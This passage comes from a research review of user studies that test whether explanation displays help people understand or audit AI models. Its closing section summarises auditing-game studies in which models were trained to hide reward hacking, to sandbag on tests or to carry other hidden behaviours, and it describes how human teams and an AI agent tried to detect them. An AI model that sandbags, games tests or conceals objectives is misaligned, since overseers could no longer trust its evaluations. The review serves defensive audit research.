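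When the model had the extra features, participants did worse with the ridge charts than with random numbers. A real explanation can therefore be less useful than a meaningless one, perhaps because it distracts people from a simpler clue that happens to work. But participants judged the quality of a model, not the cause of a prediction. Someone could identify the better model without knowing how another bedroom would change a listing's predicted price.

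*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reported that placebos were still uncommon in this research. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, had used them in an experiment on chess puzzles. An AI assistant gave some participants explanations they could act on and others placebo text. The two groups were about equally satisfied and rated the explanatory power of the text similarly, but those with actionable explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles. The placebo group may have gained false confidence from performing well during practice, when the assistant was helping.

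That result weakens the case for judging displays by satisfaction surveys, since participants' puzzle scores differed in a way that their survey answers didn't. However, the placebo text wasn't significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that people will welcome any text they are given. The participants were learning to play chess better, and their scores don't measure whether they understood how the assistant chose its moves.

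### Saliency maps and predicting a classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether saliency maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. The study recruited 1,150 crowdworkers across three scenarios and analysed data from about 240 in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw a saliency map beside each image they studied. Nobody saw maps for the new images, because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the classifier.

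The control group saw placebo maps, which predicted where a photograph would attract a viewer's eye. These maps looked like explanations but did not depend on the classifier. Another group saw no maps. Each remaining participant saw maps from one of six real methods. The table includes two of these methods and gives the share of correct predictions after the third round of study.

| Task of the classifier | No map | Placebo map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
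|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two plant families, from leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

For huskies and wolves, the classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Three of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions, and Grad-CAM helped most. Three methods also helped with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. No method significantly improved predictions for the foxes, which came from ImageNet.

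Colin and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure with the foxes. Tests of how faithfully a map reflects the classifier did not predict how much the map would help, and the maps' visual complexity did not explain the failure either. The most promising explanation was that the important regions of the two kinds of fox look alike. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not why they matter. Someone who learns that the answer depends on the ears still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. For huskies and wolves, knowing the location was nearly enough to understand what the classifier used. This explanation rests on correlations across three tasks, so it needs a more direct test.

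The researchers also conclude from the placebo maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their figures support this only weakly. Across all three rounds, the placebo group did slightly worse than the group without maps on two tasks and slightly better on the leaves, and the paper reports no significant difference between the groups.

All three scenarios measure how well people predict a model's output. The husky task comes closest to testing causes because the classifier was wrong on half of the images people saw, so anyone who thought it recognized the animals would have predicted its output badly. But the task did not separate the effect of snow from that of other things that tend to appear in the same photographs, as covering or replacing the snow would have done.

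Other experiments asked people to judge whether a classifier was right. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues showed participants four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and asked them to pick the correct one. They did so about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Colin and colleagues object that the study simplified some explanations to make the task manageable, although complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use.

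Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people accept or reject a classifier's labels with the help of either saliency maps or training images similar to the input. Overall, the maps were no more effective than the training images. On dog breeds, people using the maps did worse than the classifier alone. Telling breeds apart often depends on fine differences within the same region, such as the shape of an ear, and Colin and colleagues would expect saliency maps to fail in such cases.

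An auditor does need to know when a model is wrong, but neither experiment tested whether people knew why.

### Finding planted biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, came closer to an audit by planting biases in the training data. They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape also correlated with the type of animal, while background and posture did not. After studying one kind of display, participants said whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the classifier's decisions.

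The simplest display was a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's answer and confidence. A second showed counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's answer. Each row gradually changed one animal until the classifier classified it as the other. A third display highlighted regions linked to "concepts" that a program had extracted from the network's internal activity. The grid was the control. It showed nothing about the network's internals, so the more elaborate displays had to improve on it to be worth using.

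| Attribute | Relevant? | Simple grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Of the 240 people in the main study, 192 gave usable answers. Overall, scores with counterfactuals and with the simple grid did not differ significantly. People scored much lower with the concepts than with either of these, and below the 50% expected from random answers. Many people who saw the concepts expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted by itself, but a highlight over the animal's body covers its colour, shape and posture at once.

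Because the test included attributes that the researchers considered irrelevant, its results can be converted into hit rates and false-alarm rates. Users of the counterfactuals found more of the real biases than users of the grid (an average hit rate of about 91%, compared with 79%), but they also flagged more of the irrelevant attributes (about 25%, compared with 17%). Pooled across attributes, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for the grid and 2.0 for counterfactuals, a small difference given that the groups had only 71 and 62 people.

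The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly along with everything else. Some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered, while others dismissed the change as too small. Measurements from a second neural network, which the researchers trained to measure attributes, confirmed that the background changed, though far less than the legs, colour or block shape. The display had no scale that participants could have used to work out which group was right.

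Sixt and colleagues checked relevance by changing one attribute at a time and observing the classifier, so their test concerns causes more directly than a test of prediction does. But the line between relevant and irrelevant attributes was less clear than the table suggests. Changing the block shape reversed the classifier's answer for 3.9% of images, and bending the animal's body, which counts as posture, did so for 3.6%. Shape pushed the answer in a fairly consistent direction, while bending pushed it either way. Posture was therefore irrelevant for an auditor interested in general tendencies, but it could occasionally have been decisive for a particular answer.

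Judging by their written answers, many participants assumed that a relevant attribute had to match the classifier's answer every time. When they saw a few blue animals among those labelled Stretchy, they decided that colour didn't matter, and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of tendencies handled the exceptions better. A larger grid wouldn't correct the assumption that the match must be perfect, because it would also contain more exceptions.

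### Changing the presentation of a result

Most of these experiments changed a display's content as well as its format. For example, a synthetic image and a photograph contain different information about a unit, and two saliency methods can highlight different pixels. Some comparisons within these experiments come closer to testing format alone.

MACO's mask, for example, makes unimportant parts of a synthetic image transparent. Participants saw versions of the same result with or without the mask, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the 2021 occlusion task, photographs blurred to direct people to the patch that mattered were no more helpful than unblurred ones. Both changes removed some visual detail as well as guiding attention, so the displays weren't informationally equivalent.

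Dinu and colleagues varied the length of their bar charts, from the single most important feature to the top 19. They found no evidence that the number of bars affected people's ability to choose the more accurate model. This contradicts the common assumption that a shorter explanation is easier to use, at least for this task. The particular listing mattered far more than the number of bars, so in an experiment with only a few examples, a chart's apparent advantage could easily come from the examples.

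*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which all participants judged the size of a model's error from the same kinds of numerical information, including SHAP values. Some also read a language model's explanation of the case, while others read an explanation of a different case as a placebo. Accuracy was 45.0% without text, 47.9% with the matching explanation and 45.8% with the placebo, and the differences were not significant. Participants were significantly more confident with the matching explanation than without text. The placebo had a smaller effect on confidence, which narrowly missed significance, and confidence did not differ reliably between the two kinds of text.

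Higher confidence without better accuracy would be a reason for an auditor to leave the text out. But the experiment can't exclude a useful improvement in accuracy, because its estimate for the right text ranges from reducing the odds of a correct answer by about a third to more than doubling them. Participants also judged only the size of the model's error, not its cause.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared static and interactive explanations of a bird classifier in a study of 24 people. Participants liked having more control over what they saw, but the interactive versions introduced new difficulties. The study mainly recorded preferences and experiences, which don't show whether participants understood the classifier better.

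## Experiments with animated, interactive and stepwise displays of models

Several research groups have tested animated and interactive displays of models on users, but none showed people the same internal measurements in animated and static form and then scored their judgements of cause. Most either compared tools that contain different information or asked people to rate a tool without testing what they had learned from it. The clearest differences in accuracy come from displays of a model's written output, which people can check without knowing anything about the network.

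### Saliency maps over video of game-playing agents

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), an early experiment with a moving display, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues studied agents that play Atari video games. They blurred small regions of each frame, measured how much this changed the agent's choice of move, and coloured the regions that mattered most. In the recording, the coloured patches shift from frame to frame.

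The researchers also deliberately created flawed agents by training them on frames with extra pixels that revealed an expert's next move. These overfitted agents relied on the hints instead of learning the game. Non-experts watched recordings of overfitted and ordinary agents, with and without saliency maps, and judged which had the sounder strategy. Their judgements were more accurate with the maps. But the maps added information to the video, so the comparison doesn't show that moving maps are better than a series of still ones.

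An animated saliency map can also give viewers a false idea of what an agent is doing. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps can light up around the tunnel as it forms, so the agent seems to be aiming for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by moving the tunnel in an editable version of the game. If the agent were responding to the tunnel itself, the bright patch should have moved with it. It didn't do so reliably, which suggested that the brightness depended largely on screen position.

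Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. They tested the explanations and not the people viewing the maps, so their results don't show how often the maps mislead viewers or whether still maps would mislead fewer.

### PatchLens and Transformer Explainer

PatchLens, the browser tool in the Eiffel Tower example, lets users carry out interventions themselves. Before building it, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Ten of them were barely familiar with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the coloured grid to the model's layers. Several asked for a more direct view of how the prediction changed from layer to layer, token by token.

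The students seem to have understood the limits of a readout. One complained that the logit lens only pointed to interesting behaviour. Several described, unprompted, the kind of intervention they would need to find out whether the model used what the grid displayed. A later group of ten students, who had two hours with the first version of PatchLens, was less clear about this. Several did not remember the difference between the logit lens and patching from the introduction. Both groups were small, and neither took a scored test on the difference between a readout and an intervention.

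The main experiment had 61 participants without a formal background in AI. The researchers randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens, with a guided tutorial, and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a widely used interactive diagram of the small language model GPT-2. Participants then rated their tool, answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated their own understanding. The questions covered topics such as how a model produces text one token at a time and why a confident answer may be wrong.

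| Outcome | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. The experiment therefore doesn't show which tool taught people more. A substantial advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, but Transformer Explainer could be better by more than two points. The experiment had only enough participants to reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 points.

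Smaller decisions about the data also affect the size of the gap. All four possible answers to one question used the term "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. With all 13 questions, it shrinks to 0.54 when the analysis includes six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for screening problems. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Lincroft and colleagues adjusted for this and for a difference in how much media coverage of AI people followed, but the result barely changed.

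Even a clear difference in results between Transformer Explainer and PatchLens would not have shown which display format was better, because the tools also differ in content, tutorials and vocabulary. Transformer Explainer teaches the parts of a language model, such as attention heads, and lets users change the input text and the settings for choosing the next word. PatchLens shows predictions from intermediate layers of a much larger model and lets users swap internal states between two runs. Both are interactive, so the experiment can't measure the effect of interactivity either. A test of format could use PatchLens alone, showing some people the whole logit lens grid at once and playing the same grid to others one layer at a time.

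PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). Within each group, the people who rated themselves highest tended to score higher.

Before and after using the tool, participants rated how far they agreed that they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another, which is close to an auditor's task. More people became confident of this with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants were not then asked to explain a response, so even a clear rise would have shown only that they felt more confident.

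The groups differed most in the prompts they typed. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own, including some adapted from examples, compared with 27 in the other group. All but one of those 27 only added words to Transformer Explainer's default sentence. Lincroft and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the questions that the PatchLens tutorial had taught people to ask. For example, the tutorial uses a prompt about a favourite colour to show that a model has access only to the text it is given, and one participant rewrote the prompt to ask for their mother's name.

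PatchLens can't display anything until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests that learners try one of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. The 21 people who wrote prompts from scratch were therefore partly following the PatchLens tutorial's suggestions. Trying new inputs is a useful habit for an auditor, but the researchers did not score whether people drew correct conclusions from their prompts.

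Participants also found the two tools difficult for different reasons. PatchLens users complained more about operating the interface, and one spent a long time on patching without being sure it had worked. Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon and gaps in their background knowledge. Both groups gave their tool below-average usability scores. Mental demand was the only rating that differed clearly between the groups. PatchLens users rated it lower, but they also scored lower on the test.

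### Interactive lessons and static ones

Cho and colleagues (2026) evaluated Transformer Explainer, which they had built themselves. According to Lincroft and colleagues, its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read static blog posts or watched videos, and reported better understanding. Motion alone is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the videos moved too. Users of Transformer Explainer could also type their own text, see the diagram change, and spend their time on whatever they had not understood. The blog posts and videos may also have covered different content from the tool, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of these features.

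Gao and colleagues (2024) compared a blog tutorial with TransforLearn, a tutorial in which users click on parts of a network to see the calculations inside. TransforLearn users answered most conceptual questions more accurately than the blog's readers, and answered several of the questions significantly faster.

Zhao and colleagues controlled the content better by comparing interactive web articles with static PDF versions of the same material. A third group had no tutorial. The interactive articles improved understanding of three topics, including fairness and data representation. On the fourth topic, language models, performance fell in every group, including the one with no tutorial, so the lessons can't fully explain the drop.

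The language model article let readers hide a word in a sentence, see which words the model would put there, and then change the rest of the sentence to see how the predictions changed. This is an intervention on the input, and a good way to learn what affects an answer, but it does not show what happens inside the network. Zhao and colleagues suggested that people need more guidance to learn about language models. Lincroft and colleagues think the article's representation of the model may have been at fault, though their own experiment did not test this.

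Knowing how a model works doesn't necessarily make people better at judging its answers. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave people a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The lesson did not stop them from following incorrect recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. An interactive lesson could raise scores on a test like the one in the PatchLens study and still have this effect.

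### Animated training and step-by-step image generation

*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) animates the training of a small network. Green pulses travel from the inputs to the outputs as the network makes a prediction. Red pulses then travel back with the error signal, and the weight on each connection changes once the signal reaches the corresponding neuron. Users can pause and resume the training, and hover over a neuron to see its equation.

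Thirty-one graduate students in computer science and data science tried NeuroViz and six other tools in random order, for about five to seven minutes each. They had no set tasks and filled in a questionnaire after trying all seven. NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 81 out of 100. This was significantly higher than the scores of four other tools, but not significantly higher than the 78 for TensorFlow Playground, which also displays training in real time. NeuroViz also had the lowest average workload rating and the highest trust rating, 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the next highest tool.

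Netron, a static tool in the comparison, had the lowest usability score, 60. This is weak evidence against static displays, because Netron shows a network's structure but not its training. Other tools in the comparison explain language models or image classifiers, so students who wanted to see a simple network learn had reason to prefer NeuroViz whatever its format.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh chose open exploration because they wanted to know how well each tool supported intuition rather than performance on narrow tasks. But ratings don't show whether people's intuitions are correct. A viewer who sees weights change as each red pulse arrives might conclude that a network adjusts its last layer before it has worked out the errors for earlier ones. Training software normally works out all the errors first and then changes the weights together. A single question about this order would have tested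 whether the animation misled people, and the high trust ratings make such a check more important.

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) presents a stepwise display for an image generator. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 30 steps until a picture appears. For each step, attention maps show which parts of the picture the model associates with a word in the request. For "a bird on a branch", users move a slider through the steps to see how the maps for "bird" and "branch" form, overlap and separate. A single map averaged over all 30 steps would hide these changes.

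Eight people with relevant technical backgrounds tried it in a remote pilot study. Their median ratings for the timeline, the display of phases and their understanding of the process were at least 4 out of 5. They also answered questions, such as how many phases the bird image went through and when the maps for "bird" and "branch" differed most. Most correctly identified four phases, but the researchers had set the software to divide every image's timeline into four labelled bands, so this question tested whether people could read the display. For the question about the maps, the paper gives no score and reports only that people often chose the early to middle steps.

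The maps are readouts, and playing them in order doesn't show that attention at one step caused the bird to appear at the next. Xiao and Legrady warn that viewers may take the maps as proof of causes. To reduce this risk, they told participants that the maps were summaries and asked them to cite particular steps or regions in their answers. The pilot did not test whether participants still drew causal conclusions.

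### Written reasoning and what it can reveal

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text is output like any other, not a recording of the network's internal computation, and it can include steps that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. If an auditor finds a mistake in the text, that mistake may or may not be why the answer is wrong.

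Experiments on displays of this text still provide evidence about the effects of format, because researchers can plant an error in a known step and present nearly the same reasoning in several ways. This is much harder to do with a network's internal states.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A solution might convert the inches wrongly, leave out a step or use a number that isn't in the question. The researchers took solutions with nine kinds of planted error from an existing dataset and used a language model to turn them into four formats.

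The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats and analysed answers from 125 students. The baseline format was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. The third presented the solution as lines of simple code that users could step through, and the fourth was a graph in which arrows joined the starting numbers to the intermediate results and the answer. Each student judged whether each of ten solutions was correct and named the faulty step in any they judged incorrect.

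| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three new formats led to significantly more correct judgements than plain text, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The differences in time between pairs of formats weren't significant either. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for correct judgements, faulty steps and time. This is probably a reporting error, because three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same value, though the separate comparisons with plain text have different statistics.

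### Suspicion or better detection?

Zhou and colleagues describe the first column of results as error detection rates, but that column also includes judgements of correct solutions. Of the 500 solutions in their collection, 450 contained errors. Each student saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one, so a student who called every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. A format could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious.

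The scores still show that the graph helped people catch more errors. With a score of 73.5%, the plain-text group could have caught at most 82% of the faulty solutions, and only if it was wrong about every correct one. The graph group must have caught at least 84%, even if it never marked a correct solution as faulty.

Whether the graph users were also better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones depends on how often they marked correct solutions as faulty. The researchers chart accuracy on the correct solutions but don't state this false-alarm rate in the text. If both groups had a rate of 10%, sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.85 with plain text and 2.32 with the graph. If the graph group's rate were 40% and the plain-text group's were still 10%, d′ with the graph would fall to about 1.45, and plain text would be the better format. Each student saw only one correct solution and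 each group had around 30 students, so even an exact count of false alarms would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

The faulty-step results are better evidence, because a merely suspicious reader would still have to find the error. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a guess would rarely be right. The graph group identified the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the plain-text group, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

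Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted every student to see all nine kinds of error, and they say adding nine correct solutions would have made the test too tiring. They could instead have shown each student five faulty solutions and five correct ones, and varied the kinds of error from student to student.

Another problem with attributing the improvement to steps, code or graphs is that all three new formats had other features that plain text lacked. They had a second panel that kept the question in view, a summary of the question's important numbers, and colours that linked each quantity in the question to the same quantity in the solution. The summary and colours alone could help someone notice that a solution used 12 tiles instead of 10.

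A better comparison is between the graph and the text that appeared one step at a time, since both had the additional panel, summary, colours and buttons. The graph's advantage was five percentage points in correct judgements, which was not significant, and six in finding the faulty step. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a redesigned page can help people check a solution, but little about which part of the redesign helped. The code format had the same panel, summary and colours without revealing its steps one at a time, but it also replaced the ordinary text with code. Ordinary text with those three additions would have isolated the effect of stepping through the text, but the researchers did not test it.

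The students' ratings only partly matched their results. They rated the graph highest for understanding and for finding errors, and they did best with it. But they rated the code format the most engaging, and they most wanted to use the stepwise text for studying mathematics, although it had the lowest accuracy of the three new formats.

These students could check a solution against the question with ordinary arithmetic, whereas an auditor looking at an attribution graph usually has no independent way to see that an arrow is wrong. The planted errors were also in the text itself, so students could find them without judging what had happened inside a model.

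### Diagrams of long chains of thought

Chains of thought can run to over a hundred steps and often go back to correct earlier ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for finding errors in these chains. It places the steps along a line, marks suspected errors in red, and draws red arcs from each one to later steps that may depend on it. A second diagram groups the steps into sections and lets users trace the steps that lead to an answer. Users can also read the original text.

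The tool marks errors automatically, but it also marks many sound steps. The researchers tested it on 13 chains of thought in which people had labelled the errors. On average, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. A simpler method, which asked a language model whether each sentence contained an error, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its marks were correct.

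Chen and colleagues preferred to catch more errors because users can dismiss a false mark but may never notice a missing one. This reasoning assumes that users look at the evidence behind each mark. False marks also tend to come in groups. The researchers attribute about 44% of them to errors that spread through the diagram. For example, the program may wrongly mark an early step and then mark the steps that depend on it. To users, this would look like one mistake that had ruined much of the reasoning.

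Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two chains of thought and rated it. On average, they gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.06 for diagnosing errors. Their lowest rating for the design, 5.44, was for how clearly it showed errors spreading, and one participant could not tell which steps were connected once many lines crossed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps people more than reading plain text does, but they had no plain-text group and did not report how many errors people found or how many false marks they accepted.

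A display of text can easily lead an auditor to make a claim about mechanism. For example, one participant examined DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about a baseball player's statistics. Early steps in the chain of thought included figures marked as uncertain, and later steps repeated them as facts. The participant concluded that the model had come to treat its guess as confirmed.

He may be right, but the lines he followed don't show what DeepSeek-R1 used. Another language model had read the text and decided which statements supported which others. One way to test his explanation would be to change or remove the early figures and have DeepSeek-R1 continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, DeepSeek-R1 was probably getting it from somewhere else. ReasonDiag users can't edit the steps, although some participants asked for this.

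### Animated transitions from prompt to response

Chatbot replies usually appear word by word as the model produces them, which is a kind of animation. In *AInimation*, Wu and Masson (2026) instead designed animations that connect the reply to the user's request. If someone asks for a story about Alice, the name moves from the request to where it appears in the story. If someone asks for corrections to an email, deleted words fade out on a red background and new words fade in on a green one.

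Sixteen people compared these animations with replies that appeared all at once. Pilot tests had also included the usual word-by-word display, but it was a weak comparison because participants could not do most of the tasks until the reply was complete. In the main experiments, people had equal time with both displays, so when an animation lasted four seconds, the instant reply stayed on the screen four seconds longer.

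In the first experiment, participants followed two items from a request into the reply and, after the reply disappeared, clicked where the items had been. With animation, their clicks were on average 47.5 pixels closer to the right place. In the second experiment, participants estimated how many words or objects the model had added and removed. With animation, their average error fell from about 5.3 to 2.1. The improvement was largest when they compared two texts and smallest when they compared two images, where they made few errors with or without animation.

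Wu and Masson measured gains in accuracy, and they controlled viewing time, which many comparisons of displays fail to do. But the two displays contained different information. In the second experiment, the animation marked every change in red or green, while the instant reply marked none. A still page with the changes marked, like tracked changes in a word processor, might have worked as well or better, because people could have counted the marks without remembering them.

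The third experiment measured only how confident participants were that the model had followed an instruction, such as changing only one sentence. They were 0.62 points more confident on a five-point scale with the animations, and Wu and Masson describe this as a 20% improvement in verification. However, every reply had followed the instruction, although participants had been warned that some might not. The animations could therefore have produced the same result by making people trust every reply. Testing whether they improved verification would have required including replies that broke the instructions.

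The animations also appear to reveal causes. Wu and Masson say that two items should be linked only if removing the first from the request would remove the second from the reply. One could test this causal claim by deleting words from the request and running the model again. Their automatic system instead has a language model read the request and the reply and decide which parts belong together. The resulting animation uses no information from the internal states of the model that wrote the reply.

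Some participants nevertheless thought the animations showed the model at work. One enjoyed seeing "a bit of behind the scenes", and another wanted to use them to identify the source of a response. Wu and Masson did not examine how many others had the same impression, or whether a still picture with lines between the matching words would also have created it.

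## Observations of auditors and practitioners at work

In most experiments on displays of models, participants used one display briefly and had to answer questions about it. Auditors at work may spend days on a model, combine several tools, and ignore any tool they don't trust. Researchers who observe this work can see which evidence people rely on and where they go wrong. But they rarely show different people the same result in different formats, so they usually can't tell how much the format affected people's judgements.

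### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored) and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

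Four teams are too few to establish even the overall success rate, since three successes out of four give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%. They provide even less evidence about the effect of a display. If two teams had used attribution graphs and two had used tables, three successes would have meant two in one pair and one in the other, even if the format made no difference. Teams also differ in skill and in how they divide their time, and a team that finds an early clue may never open its other tools.

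### An audit for hidden abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of a human team at work. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Two of the other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team had added to confuse investigators.

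The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models without retraining them, then another 80 with retraining allowed. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and trained probes to detect deception from the models' internal states. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Actually sandbagging? | After the first phase | After the second phase |
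|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was right only about Oak, one of the two sandbaggers. It had missed the other and falsely accused all three sound models, so it would have done better by calling all five sandbaggers or all five sound. The team was probably less certain than it appears from these results, because winning the game required a probability of at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each sound model.

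The probes had pointed to Cedar, whose scores were high on many tests and more consistently high than any other model's. The blue team noticed this but didn't trust the probes enough to act on it, and declared Cedar the only model fit for use. An experiment that asked people for a verdict from the probe scores alone would have missed this problem, because they would have had nothing else to rely on.

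Format may have contributed to the team's distrust. Taylor and colleagues present the probe results as averages over all the tokens in each answer. After the game, they concluded that looking more closely at which tokens the probes responded to could have given the team more confidence in some of the probes, though probably not much more. The token-level view had already helped the team see that double negatives were setting off the probes on Baobab and Oak, but the team could not remove this effect to find out whether any sign of sandbagging remained. The researchers also knew the answers by the time they suggested the closer look, and they did not test it on a second team.

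The blue team's expectations also affected its judgements. Yew was identical to a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, except for extra layers that did nothing. But the team expected the models under investigation to be more capable than the reference, so it found much of Yew's behaviour suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed.

Automated summaries could add to such suspicions. One AI tool that read transcripts for the team reported that Baobab had answered 49.9% of a set of science questions correctly. It suggested that a score so close to 50% might be deliberate, although Baobab was sound.

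Labels on internal features could have misled the blue team in a similar way. Taylor and colleagues later examined the ordinary Llama model from which the red team had made both sandbaggers. Its most active feature during the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. The researchers suspect that the blue team would have taken this feature as evidence of sandbagging if it had appeared in a model under investigation.

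In the second phase, the team retrained models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's performance rose sharply on many tests, which convinced the team that the model had been sandbagging. But Baobab also improved by 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The team ran out of time to try the method on Yew, or on the hacking puzzles where Oak sandbagged, and a different display would not have supplied those results.

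### An AI investigator in place of a person

Researchers can't rerun a game with people who already know the answer. *AuditBench*, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

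With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second language model to write many text openings, had the investigated model continue them, and returned all the results. Tools that read or changed internal states did less well. They helped on some models but not on the hardest ones, and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

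Sheshadri and colleagues also judged some tools by whether their output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Several tools that did well on this measure did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often failed to use an available tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. Tools could also distract the agent. In some runs, it could read summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program, Petri, had held with the model. When the agent read them, it asked the model about a third as many questions as in runs with chat alone, and in half of these runs its questions pursued ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. With the summaries, the agent more often discovered that a model deferred to users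 who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but less often discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60).

The agent also misread good evidence. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. A readout of its internal features included a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this change directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

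A person could make any of these mistakes, so the experiment is a reason to test displays on their users instead of judging only the information in the displays. But its numbers don't apply to people. The agent received text, so colour, layout and motion could not have affected it, and a person might notice a pattern in a grid that the agent would miss in a list. Another limitation is that the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

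The results don't isolate the effect of format on the AI agent either. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of several internal tools heavily because it was too long and noisy for the agent to use, which changed the information as well as its presentation. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would have reported one in a model that had none.

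### Scoring explanations by what they predict

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Its program searches a model's responses, mostly to real users' requests, for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the request, generates new responses, and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

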